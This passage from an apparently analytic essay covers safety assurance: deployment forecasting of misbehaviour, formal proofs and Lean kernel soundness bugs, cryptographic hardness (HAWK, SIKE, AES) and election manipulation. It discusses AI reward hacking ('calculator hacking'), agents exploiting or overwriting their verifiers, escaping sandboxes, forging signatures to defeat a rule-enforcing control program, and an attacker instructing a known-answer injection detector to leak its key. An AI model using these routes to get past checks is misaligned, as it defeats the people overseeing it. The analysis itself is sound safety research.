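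In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer, and had a new model write a replacement. They used how often the new answers misbehaved to forecast the rate of misbehavior after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

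The researchers' largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting a form of reward hacking they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so better engineering might reduce it. Even then, the method could miss rare misbehaviours. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent, and one that occurred in 0.002 percent of answers could still appear 20 times in a million.

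### When the optimizer searches instead of sampling

These are all estimates of how often failures occur among queries from some distribution, but an optimizer looking for a failure doesn't draw its queries from that distribution.

Suppose a filter accepts any message containing a certain twelve-digit code, which a programmer added for debugging and forgot to remove. A random twelve-digit number has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching it. Ten thousand random tests will almost certainly miss the code, and a million random attempts after release would have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

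Now suppose that the filter compares the digits from left to right and takes slightly longer to refuse a message when more of them match. An optimizer that can measure the delay needs at most ten attempts to find each digit in turn, so it will have the whole code after at most 120 attempts. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* gives a probability of about one in eight billion that 120 random attempts would find the code.

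The formula was correct for random, independent attempts like Garrabrant's draws, where selection happened only at the end. It doesn't apply to these attempts, because the optimizer uses what it learned from earlier ones to decide where to look next. Real optimizers can therefore often do much better than independent draws, and one that can read the filter's source code may need just one attempt.

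Training creates a similar problem because it reinforces exploits, even those the agent finds by accident. The failure rate *p* then rises during the deployment or training run that the developers were trying to assess, so a bound from earlier tests no longer applies.

The rule of three is also unreliable when testers are searching for exploits. An automated attacker may make ten thousand attempts that are all variations on one idea, and counting them as independent tests greatly exaggerates the evidence. But a skilled tester who reads the code and tries five well-chosen attacks may provide better evidence than ten thousand random inputs.

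A failed search is stronger evidence that no exploit exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose testers initially think there is a 50 percent chance that an exploit exists. If their search would find an existing exploit 90 percent of the time, then by Bayes' theorem a failed search should reduce this chance to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. If it would find one 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 47 percent. Testers rarely have a good estimate of how likely their search is to find an exploit.

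Any exploit that remains after the search is one that this search was bad at finding. A different or stronger optimizer may find it easily, so combining the 9 percent figure with the testers' own failure rate can't predict what a new model will do.

Searching for failures can also give a misleading measure of risk. Jones and colleagues note that an optimizer can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use while missing common ones because it searched in the wrong place. Developers need a representative sample to learn about accidents in ordinary use, and the strongest search they can get to learn about deliberate attacks. If one method finds no failures, the other still might.

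### How a proof covers every input

A proof can cover all inputs without testing them one by one. Suppose an agent may spend at most 100 credits, and each purchase needs approval from a small program called the guard. The guard keeps a running total, which starts at zero. When the agent asks to spend *c* credits, where *c* is a non-negative whole number, the guard checks whether the total plus *c* is at most 100. If so, it approves the purchase and adds *c* to the total. If not, it refuses and leaves the total unchanged.

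The agent can send any number of requests, of any size and in any order, so no list of tests will cover every possibility. But we can prove that the agent never spends more than 100 credits by using an invariant, a property that stays true while a program runs. Here the invariant is that the total equals the amount spent and is at most 100. This is true at the start, when both are zero. If it is true before a request, it is also true afterwards, because the guard either refuses the request and changes nothing or approves a purchase that keeps the total within the limit. By induction, it is true after any number of requests.

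This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its requests. A more capable agent may use its 100 credits for something worse, but being clever won't get the guard to approve the 101st. A clean record of ten thousand requests doesn't give that assurance about an agent that searches for exploits.

A particular program may have a proof like this even though Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe. Kang and Kim add that some safe programs have no proof in a given mathematical theory, and that the search for a proof may fail even if one exists. If the search succeeds, though, the result doesn't depend on trusting whoever found it. A strong optimizer can therefore help the defender by proposing proofs, even if developers don't trust it, because a reliable checker will reject the bad ones.

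Programmers have used such methods to verify real software. Kang and Kim mention Gerwin Klein and colleagues' work on seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), and Xavier Leroy's verification of a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, would apply the same approach to AI systems. Kang and Kim recommend that developers build a system containing an agent with a safety proof in mind, and complete the proof before anyone deploys the system. Proving a finished system safe is harder if nobody designed it for that.

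### Where the risk goes after a proof

A proof doesn't remove all the risk. Kang and Kim identify four other things that must be right before a proof about the guard can support any conclusion about the real agent's spending: the program that checks the proof, the mathematical theory behind it, the definition of safety, and the match between the mathematical model and the deployed system.

Large proofs are too long for people to check reliably by hand, so researchers write them in a form that a computer can check. Lean is a widely used programming language and proof checker. Its kernel, a relatively small part of the program, makes the final check on each proof. A soundness bug in the kernel lets it accept an invalid proof. People usually demonstrate such a bug by getting the kernel to accept a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof and from which any other statement follows.

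In the summer of 2026, researchers using AI found several soundness bugs in Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the July release notes from Lean (2026). To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to get bad proofs accepted. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

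The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians believe this, but nobody has proved it. The disproof was invalid and relied on a missing check in the kernel. Comparator did not stop it, according to the Lean notes for version 4.32.2.

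One defence is to check the proof again with a separately written program, but Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean. The official postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel had skipped but failed to check something else, and the disproof exploited both flaws. Nanoda's developer had already fixed that program's flaw, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

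This episode illustrates why probabilities calculated for random errors don't apply to a search. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in a million, and their errors are independent. A random invalid proof then has a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing both. But an optimizer that has found a flaw in each can try to build one proof that exploits both. A second checker still helps, because the optimizer now needs two flaws it can combine, but it doesn't reduce the risk by a factor of a million.

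In September, the Lean notes for version 4.34.0 described three new bugs that made it possible to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from one of the bugs. Nanoda caught both, but it accepted the false proof from another bug. The third bug was in the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while Lean runs, and did not affect checkers built without it.

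Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw outside Lean's kernel that made Lean display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The security company found the flaw while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6.

These bugs give ordinary mathematicians little reason to doubt their work. According to Lean's September notes, the three exploits needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter when someone checks proofs from an untrusted source. A developer who rewards an AI agent for producing proofs is in that situation. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a commentary on the false disproof, points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, a well-established alternative to Lean.

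"This checker accepts only valid proofs" is itself a Π1 claim, and for Lean's kernel, part of the evidence for it was that people had not found more bugs. Stronger AI models then helped find several within about two months. Developers can reduce the risk that a bug lets an invalid proof through by keeping the kernel small, using several checkers, or proving the kernel correct, though someone then has to check that proof too.

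A proof also depends on the axioms and rules of some mathematical theory. If the theory is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove both a statement and its opposite, a proof in it is worthless. For the kind of safety claim discussed here, the theory only needs to be consistent. Suppose a consistent theory proved the guard safe, but some sequence of requests made it overspend. Anyone could run the guard on that sequence, record each step, and turn the record into a proof in the same theory that the guard is unsafe. The theory would then prove both claims, which a consistent theory can't do.

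Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so this assumption never goes away completely. It is still the least worrying of the four. Kang and Kim note that all proofs in a theory share it and that logicians have studied it for a century, whereas a new sandbox brings a new claim that perhaps only a few testers have examined.

The proof about the guard covers only the amount the agent spends through it. If the developers wanted to prevent financial harm, an agent could satisfy the formal definition of safety and still cause that harm by spending 100 credits on something ruinous. A proof checker can't detect this mistake because it uses only the formal definition. People have to read the definition and decide whether it captures what they meant.

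Some goals are easier to state mathematically than others. "Spend no more than 100 credits" is easy, and "never write outside this folder" may be too. Nobody knows how to define "do nothing harmful" as precisely, which limits how much of an AI system's safety a proof can cover. The same difficulty exists in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, many with proofs for Lean to check. The catalogue of those formal proofs lists its review status as unchecked, so readers still have to ask whether each formal statement matches what mathematicians meant.

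A proof about a model of a system applies to the real system only if the two match. The guard's proof uses ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can hold only values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. A larger sum wraps around and starts again from zero. Suppose the total is 60 and the agent asks to spend 4,294,967,290 credits. The true sum is 4,294,967,350, but the computer stores 54. Since 54 is less than 100, the guard approves a purchase of more than four billion credits. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover the deployed program, which uses 32-bit numbers.

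Something similar happened to lean-zip, a program written in Lean with formal proofs of correctness. In April 2026, kirancodes.me reported that an automated bug-finding tool had found that a specially made 156-byte ZIP file could overflow a memory buffer in the Lean runtime, which the proofs assumed to be correct. The tool also found a way to crash the program through its archive parser, which the proofs did not cover.

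Kang and Kim also place the July failure in this category, because the deployed environment could do things that the developers' model of it had left out. A proof about that model would have been valid but would not have stopped the agents from escaping. They argue that the match between model and environment must be rechecked for every deployment, since an adversary can test it directly on the running system. One remedy for the guard is to prove the same property for 32-bit numbers, which would expose the missing overflow check. But the new proof would still assume that the processor adds correctly and that the agent has no other way to pay.

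## When computational hardness is a sound basis for safety: the case of cryptography

Anyone who finds a cipher's key can read its messages, and an attacker with unlimited time could find it by trying every possibility. Because the key exists, cryptographers can't prove that there is nothing to find, as one can for the spending guard. They can't even prove that finding the key takes a long time, because a general proof would settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open problem in computer science.

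Cryptography rests on the assumption that attackers will search for an exploit and fail to find one. Banks and governments have relied on this assumption for decades, mostly with good results, because cryptographers have strict standards for when it is reasonable.

### What cryptographers ask of an assumption

Cryptographers start with a precisely stated problem. For example, an attacker receives the product of two random 1,024-bit primes and must find the primes. The hardness assumption is that no feasible algorithm can do this with more than a negligible chance of success. The assumption concerns random instances because users draw their keys at random. Knowing that some numbers are hard to factor would not be enough, since a user's own number might still be easy.

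The next step is to prove that breaking the cipher would solve the problem. In 1979, Michael Rabin proposed a cipher whose public key is a number *N*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. Someone who knows the primes can undo this by taking square roots.

Suppose someone builds a machine that finds these square roots without the primes. Take *N* = 77 and pretend we can't factor it. We pick 5, square it, and give the machine 25. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave a remainder of 25 when divided by 77, namely 5, 16, 61 and 72, and the machine has no information about which one we picked. If it returns 61, we subtract 5 and get 56, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If it returns 16, the difference is 11, the other factor. The machine gives a useful answer half the time. When it doesn't, we try again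 with a new number.

The machine therefore factors *N*, regardless of how it works inside. Cryptographers call such a proof a reduction. It covers attacks that nobody has thought of, but only those within its threat model. An attacker who can persuade the owner to decrypt numbers of the attacker's choosing can use the owner in place of the machine and factor *N* by following the proof.

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Moni Naor asked how anyone would show that an assumption is false. Ideally, someone can publish random challenges that a successful attacker could solve and anyone could check. Factoring meets this standard because checking an answer takes one multiplication. In *Cryptographic Assumptions: A Position Paper* (2016), Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai objected to assumptions that merely restate the security of the scheme they support, since a proof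 from such an assumption establishes almost nothing. They wanted problems independent of any particular scheme, which other researchers also have reasons to attack.

After that, the evidence is years of failed public attempts to find a practical attack. This evidence has all the weaknesses of any record of failed searches, but cryptanalysts (researchers who try to break ciphers) also publish attacks that need far too much computation to run. Users can therefore often see the computation needed for the best known attack falling before an attack becomes practical.

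Two further conditions limit the damage if the assumption proves weaker than expected. First, the defender can raise a security parameter, such as the key length, with little extra work. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, and a later section covers how long such a margin lasts. Second, the defender can replace the scheme, although a new cipher does not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

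### Why NP-hardness is not enough

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, but this would mean only that every fast algorithm fails on some instances. For a cipher to be secure, the instances produced by its own keys must be among the hard ones.

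Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher in 1978 that used the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers on a list add up to a given total. The problem is NP-hard in general, but easy if each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, as in 2, 5, 9, 20. To make 31 from this list, we need the 20, because the others add up to only 16. That leaves 11, so we need the 9, and then the 2.

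Merkle and Hellman disguised an easy list as a hard one. If we multiply each number by 17 and keep the remainder after dividing by 41, the list becomes 34, 3, 30, 12, which is the public key. To send the bits 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth numbers and transmits 76. The recipient multiplies 76 by 29, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 41. The result is 31, and the recipient uses the easy list to recover the bits from it. An eavesdropper, who has only the public list and the total, seems to face the general knapsack problem.

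In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise. An easy list has to begin with numbers that are tiny compared with the modulus, which is 41 here and was about 200 bits long in the real scheme. Some multiplier therefore makes several of the public numbers tiny at once, which would almost never happen with a random list. Shamir's method searches for such a multiplier. It doesn't have to find the owner's, because any multiplier that produces another easy list will do.

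The attack's running time grows only as a fixed power of the key length (polynomial time), and it works on almost all keys. Merkle, who had offered $100 for a break, then offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a version that repeated the disguise, and Ernest Brickell did so in 1984. Neither attack made the knapsack problem easier in general. Merkle and Hellman had a precise problem and a public challenge, but no evidence that their key generator produced hard instances.

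### From the hardest lattice to a random one

In 1996, Miklós Ajtai supplied evidence of this kind for a different problem, which involves lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. When a lattice is described using very long vectors, it is hard to find the shortest step from one point to another. Ajtai proved that anyone who can solve random instances of a certain lattice problem can also find fairly short steps in every lattice of a related size.

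Roughly, the argument starts with any lattice. We take many small random steps from the origin, each just long enough that its position within a cell of the lattice looks random. These positions form a random instance from which the original lattice can't be recognized. Someone who can solve random instances can tell us how to add and subtract a few of the positions so that they cancel out. Combining the original steps in the same way gives, after a small correction for rounding, a point of the lattice. Because we combined only a few small steps, this point is close to the origin, and the vector from the origin to it is the short vector we wanted.

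If the problem is hard for some lattices, random instances are hard too, because a method that solved random instances could be used to solve the problem for every lattice. This is called a worst-case to average-case reduction. In 2005 Oded Regev proved a similar result for a problem that now underlies much lattice-based encryption. His proof used a quantum algorithm.

The guarantee for lattice cryptography rests on the hardness of finding vectors within some factor of the shortest length, which is probably not NP-hard. The reduction behind it also loses so much efficiency that designers instead choose key lengths by how much computation the best known attack needs. And the reduction only transfers hardness from the worst case to the average case, so it can't help if the hardest instances are easier than everyone thought.

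### The collapse of SIKE

SIKE was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for encryption that would withstand quantum computers. The scheme used isogenies, certain maps between elliptic curves. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on it. The attack completely broke SIKE in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

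SIKE's protocol revealed where its secret map sent certain points so that two people could agree on a key. Castryck and Decru's attack combined this information with a theorem from 1997. Researchers had studied the underlying scheme since 2011, but few had looked at that area of mathematics. The attack was so fast that longer keys would not have made SIKE secure.

The general problem of finding an isogeny between two curves is still open. SIKE's designers relied on the hardness of a special case in which extra information is given, much as Merkle and Hellman relied on knapsacks of a special form. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists SQIsign, which also uses isogenies.

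### How HAWK lost much of its margin

HAWK, which reached the same round, is a digital signature scheme. The owner of a secret key signs a file, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The secret key is a matrix *B* used to disguise a simple square grid, and the public key is *Q* = *B*\**B*, where *B*\* is the conjugate transpose of *B*. An attacker who finds any matrix *B′* with *B′*\**B′* = *Q* can forge signatures, even if *B′* isn't *B*.

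Until July 2026, the best known way to find such a matrix was to look for short vectors in a lattice of dimension 2*n*, where *n* is 512 or 1,024 in the versions meant for use. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, describes a better method that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview largely developed.

The attack compares the secret key *B* with an altered copy of itself, τ(*B*). The entries of *B* are polynomials in a number ζ, and τ replaces ζ with −ζ, which flips the sign of every odd power. Let *V* = *B*⁻¹τ(*B*). The attacker doesn't know *B*, but can use the public key to compute a lattice of dimension *n* that has *V* among its shortest vectors. This lattice is nearly a square grid, but its structure is hidden. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, published a method in 2023 for recovering such hidden grids, and an adapted version needs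 to solve shortest-vector problems of dimension only *n*/2 + 1. A simple test of odd and even entries then identifies *V*, and a further run of Ducas's algorithm yields a working key.

The table compares the estimated cost of the attack, in logic-gate operations, with NIST's benchmark for the security category that each version aimed at.

| Version | NIST benchmark | Designers' estimate | New attack, upper bound | New attack, heuristic estimate |
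|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^143 | 2^150 | 2^108 | about 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^272 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 2^147 |

The attack on HAWK-512 takes at most 2^108 operations instead of 2^150, a reduction by a factor of at least four trillion. It would still be impractical, and the number of operations still grows exponentially with *n*. Anthropic describes the result as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The heuristic estimates support that description, since their exponents fall by nearly half, but the exponents in the upper bounds fall by only 28 and 37 percent.

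Straznickas and Weis also recovered two keys of HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK that the designers had published as a target for attackers. Each key took no more than a few hours on one server. The post gives the expected work of breaking HAWK-256 as 2^64 before the attack and 2^38 after. The paper gives the earlier figure as 2^62, but the difference doesn't affect the result, because anyone can check that a recovered key signs correctly.

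*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition on July 29, the day after publication. They had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic sent it to them. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Ducas says that the attack did not completely break HAWK and that people could still use it securely, but not efficiently enough to compete. The figures in the table support this. HAWK-1024 still clears the 2^143 benchmark for the lowest security category, though only narrowly on the heuristic estimate, and it needs keys meant for the highest category to do so.

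Anthropic contrasts the attack's 60 hours of work, which cost about $100,000, with two years of expert review. The review was probably longer, since submissions were due in June 2023, according to the PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025), and NIST advanced HAWK to the third round in May 2026. The person directing the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. One AI agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before a second agent got it to work, so a search by the first agent alone would have found nothing.

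But the 60 hours of work built on years of human research. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry could attack the key at least quadratically faster, which would halve the number of security bits. They didn't know whether an attacker could find one. Van Gent told Leiden University that only one modest step had been missing, and somebody reached similar results without the model later that week. Ducas counted three or four earlier attacks that had come very close.

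HAWK had also looked weak by cryptographers' own standards. Its security proof needed a second assumption, that an attacker who sees some short vectors cannot feasibly find another. Other researchers broke that assumption in 2024, and the designers amended its definition to exclude the attack. After enough such repairs, making the assumption is close to assuming that the scheme is secure, which Goldwasser and Kalai had warned against. NIST called HAWK's assumptions "relatively novel" when it advanced the scheme, as quoted in Mattsson's forum post *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

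Public review also has to catch false attacks. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey et al., 2026) described an attack that would run in polynomial time if four unproven claims about numbers held. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of AI models. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts in dimension 8 and in none of 51 attempts in dimension 16. The 51 failures are weak evidence against the attack, because at the dimension 8 success rate, 51 attempts would all fail about 70 percent of the time. Stronger evidence came from a quantity related to the number of guesses the attack needs, which rose from 242 to 87,330 between the two dimensions, far faster than one of the four claims allowed.

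### What happened to seven rounds of AES

AES-128, a version of the most widely used block cipher, scrambles its input in ten rounds. No one has proved that breaking it is at least as hard as solving a famous mathematical problem. Cryptographers trust it because it has withstood more than two decades of public attempts to break it, and they measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds.

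The attack on seven rounds assumes that the attacker can have inputs of their choice encrypted under the unknown key. Earlier attacks of this type build a huge table of intermediate results, and at one stage they try 256 values of an unknown quantity and look each one up. Claude Mythos Preview found a fingerprint of the data that stays the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. This fingerprint takes longer to compute, but after some further savings, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, according to Anthropic. Developing it cost roughly $100,000.

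An 800-fold speed-up removes less than ten bits of security. The work this attack builds on also assumes 2^105 chosen inputs, which would take a defender more than a quadrillion years to encrypt at a billion per second. The attack doesn't reach the cipher's full ten rounds.

The model's first runs ended with reports that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas, so the early runs had failed partly through lack of effort. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, because nobody can test it by running it.

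Other ciphers' security margins have shrunk much faster. LEA is a cipher for small devices, and its 128-bit version has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 rounds took 2^86 operations. Anthropic reports, as a preliminary result, that Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that finishes within an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, but anyone who had used only 13 rounds to save battery power would have suddenly lost all protection. Researchers have studied AES far more than most ciphers, so its small loss of margin is a poor guide to what a strong model might find in the others.

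### Do cryptographic guarantees hold against any intelligence?

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using cryptography to control an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions. The AI can send commands to a car, for example, only through a small program that runs on separate hardware and replaces any forbidden command with a safe one. Digital signatures prevent the AI from altering this program or its rules. The paper excludes physical attacks and assumes that people can write adequate rules.

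They argue that cryptographic guarantees hold however intelligent the adversary is, provided the underlying assumptions remain valid and secret keys don't leak. HAWK doesn't refute this claim, because a reduction covers every attacker. But they also conclude that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. They calculate that trying every 256-bit key would take eight billion people, each with a 128-core computer, about 6 × 10^47 years.

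That conclusion doesn't follow. The attackers found mathematics that made breaking HAWK easier than its designers had believed, and they did it without a leaked key or a search through every key. A more intelligent adversary would presumably be better at finding such mathematics. RSA-3072, a signature method that Wang and colleagues list as widely proven, is another counterexample. NIST rates its 3,072-bit keys at only 128 bits of security because factoring is much faster than guessing, and a large quantum computer could break them with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994.

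The formal proof in *Governable AI* has a similar gap. A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and the owner of a key signs the fingerprint instead of the file. The proof takes as an axiom that two different files never share a fingerprint, which is a stronger claim than that nobody will find two that do. The axiom is false because there are more possible files than fingerprints. Wang and colleagues reply that the chance of a collision is negligible, but this applies to accidental collisions, and an attacker would look for one deliberately. Researchers found collisions in MD5, a once-popular hash function, in 2004, and the spyware Flame later used one to pass off its code as Microsoft's. An AI that could find collisions might get a harmless set of rules signed and then swap in a dangerous set with the same fingerprint.

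Another axiom is that each public key has exactly one private key. In the attack on HAWK, two runs against the same public key produced two different private keys, and both passed the official signature check.

Some cryptographic guarantees hold no matter how intelligent the attacker is. Suppose two people have secretly shared the result of a coin toss. To send one bit, the sender flips the bit if the coin came up heads and leaves it alone otherwise. An eavesdropper is equally likely to see a 0 or a 1 whatever the message was, so the intercepted bit reveals nothing about it. Similar methods can authenticate messages, but both parties need a supply of fresh secret bits. Signatures that anyone can check with a public key can't offer this protection. The public key determines which signatures are valid, so an attacker with unlimited computing power can always find a valid one.

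The security of the other signatures depends on whether a fast attack exists, which nobody knows. Cong Ling, a co-author of the failed polynomial-time attack, wrote to a NIST forum that in the worst case AI would break every cryptosystem designed by humans. Saarinen, who reproduces the message, is more hopeful because AI "can't find bugs that aren't there". The two views are compatible, and a fast attack may exist for some schemes but not others.

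An AI that wanted to escape its controls would also have no reason to publish an attack. HAWK's designers could withdraw it in time because the people who found the attack told them. In the setting of *Governable AI*, the opponent is the AI itself, which is also the strongest searcher for attacks, so the public record covers only weaker searchers. Replacing the scheme is also harder, because the rule-enforcing program checks new rules with a built-in public key. If the AI can forge signatures for that key, the program can't distinguish an emergency update from a forgery.

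### The missing assumption for AI agents

A provable defence needs a security assumption, such as that factoring is hard or that an attacker can't tamper with the hardware. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what this assumption could be for AI agents.

One candidate is that an agent never follows instructions hidden in the emails and web pages it reads. This is hard to state precisely, because agents sometimes should follow instructions they read, such as those in a tool's documentation. An agent that followed no such instructions could still copy a harmful example from the documentation.

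Some defences resemble cryptography without having its guarantees. In known-answer detection, a second model receives a secret key, an instruction to repeat the key, and the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it. One such detector was nearly perfect against existing attacks. But the key is in the same input as the attacker's text, so the attacker can instruct the model to repeat the key and then carry out the attack. The secrecy of the key depends on how the model responds to that text, and nobody has reduced this to a problem others have studied.

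Christodorescu and colleagues also want guarantees against attackers with no computational limits. A hardness assumption can't provide those guarantees. They would require a counting argument, like the one for the coin toss, or a mechanism outside the model that makes the harmful action impossible.

Suppose developers claim their coding agent will not find a flaw in its verifier, the program that checks its work and assigns the reward. For the date function, they could define a flaw precisely as a case where the verifier passes a function that gives the wrong answer for some pair of dates. Nobody has a comparable definition for a task such as writing readable code.

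A deeper problem is that the verifier is one fixed program, whereas a cipher's key is drawn at random after the attacker has settled on a method. If the verifier has a flaw, some very short program prints an input that exploits it, so the claim that no feasible algorithm can find one is false. The developers can only mean that the agent won't come across such an input. Drawing twenty new pairs of dates for each submission makes the tests random, but the program that runs them is still fixed.

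There is also no reduction showing that finding a flaw in the verifier would require solving a problem that mathematicians have struggled with. The flaw may be a missing check or a file that the agent can overwrite. The developers could make their claim that exploits are hard to find refutable by publishing the verifier and paying for exploits. Even then, a verifier written for one training run might be attacked for only a few weeks, while AES has been attacked for decades.

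The verifier has no security parameter either. Two hundred tests are harder to pass by luck than twenty, but the extra tests don't stop an agent that can edit the file where the results are stored. Developers can replace a faulty verifier, but they have to notice the flaw first, and by then the agent may have learned to look for flaws in the next one.

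## When computational hardness gives little protection: manipulating elections

Merkle and Hellman's knapsack cipher failed because its keys produced easy instances of an NP-hard problem. Voting theorists ran into a similar problem. Voters can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences, and no reasonable voting rule prevents this entirely, so some researchers looked for rules under which a useful lie would be too hard to compute. They found such rules, but their proofs covered only the hardest elections. In most others, a useful lie is easy to find if one exists.

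### Almost every rule rewards some lie

Ireland elects its president by the single transferable vote (STV), in which voters rank all the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first places, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next candidate ranked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority.

Suppose eleven people have to choose between Ann, Bob and Cat, and their true preferences are as follows.

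| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ann | Bob | Cat |
| 4 | Bob | Cat | Ann |
| 3 | Cat | Ann | Bob |

If everyone votes honestly, Cat drops out, her three ballots pass to Ann, and Ann beats Bob by seven to four. But if one of Bob's supporters puts Cat first instead, Ann and Cat have four first places each and Bob has three. Bob drops out, his three ballots pass to Cat, and Cat beats Ann by seven to four, so the voter who lied gets her second choice instead of her last.

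Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that almost every voting rule has this weakness. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers social choice functions, which take a complete ranking of the candidates from each voter and return one winner. Such a function is manipulable if, for at least one set of rankings, some voter can get a winner she truly prefers by submitting a false ranking while the other ballots stay the same. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that a social choice function is manipulable if it can elect at least three different candidates and its outcome depends on more than one voter.

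Majority voting between two candidates is therefore exempt, as is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. Nobody can claim that any other rule that doesn't use chance is free of exploits, but election organisers can still claim that finding one takes too much work.

### Hardness as a barrier

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed this defence in 1989. With three candidates there are only six possible ballots, so a voter who knows how everyone else will vote can try them all. With twenty candidates there are about 2.4 × 10^18. For most well-known rules a voter can take a shortcut, but Bartholdi and his co-authors proved that under one rule, a variant of Copeland voting, it is NP-hard to find a ballot that works. (Copeland voting compares the candidates in pairs and elects the one who wins the most comparisons.)

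In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for STV, provided the number of candidates can grow without limit. Changing one ballot can affect who drops out in an early round, which can alter every later round. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, quotes them as saying that STV is apparently the only rule in actual use that is "computationally resistant to manipulation".

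Many later papers proved that other voting rules were hard to manipulate. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, mention one common justification for relying on such proofs. The argument is that when computer programs vote on behalf of their users, the manipulators are programs too, with neither human intuition nor the computing power to solve NP-hard problems. This assumes that manipulators will fail to find an exploit, and NP-hardness supports only part of that assumption, because manipulators don't need a method that works in every election.

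### An attack that usually works

In *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) asked whether a voting rule could be hard to manipulate in, say, 99 percent of cases. They considered only elections in which the manipulators can change the result, and described a simple attack that uses the rule as a black box.

The manipulators try any set of ballots and note who wins. Then they go through the other candidates one by one, each time ranking that candidate first and the original winner last, and check whether the winner changes. In the election above, the dishonest voter would begin with her honest ballot, which elects Ann. Ranking Bob first and Ann last gives the same ballot, but ranking Cat first and Ann last elects Cat. With *m* candidates, the manipulators compute the winner at most *m* times.

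Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the attack succeeds whenever an election meets two conditions. The first is that the manipulators can elect either of exactly two candidates. The second is that the election is weakly monotone, which means that if the manipulators put a candidate who could win at the top of their ballots and another at the bottom, the one at the bottom doesn't win. If 95 percent of manipulable elections under some voting rule meet both conditions, at most 5 percent can be hard to manipulate.

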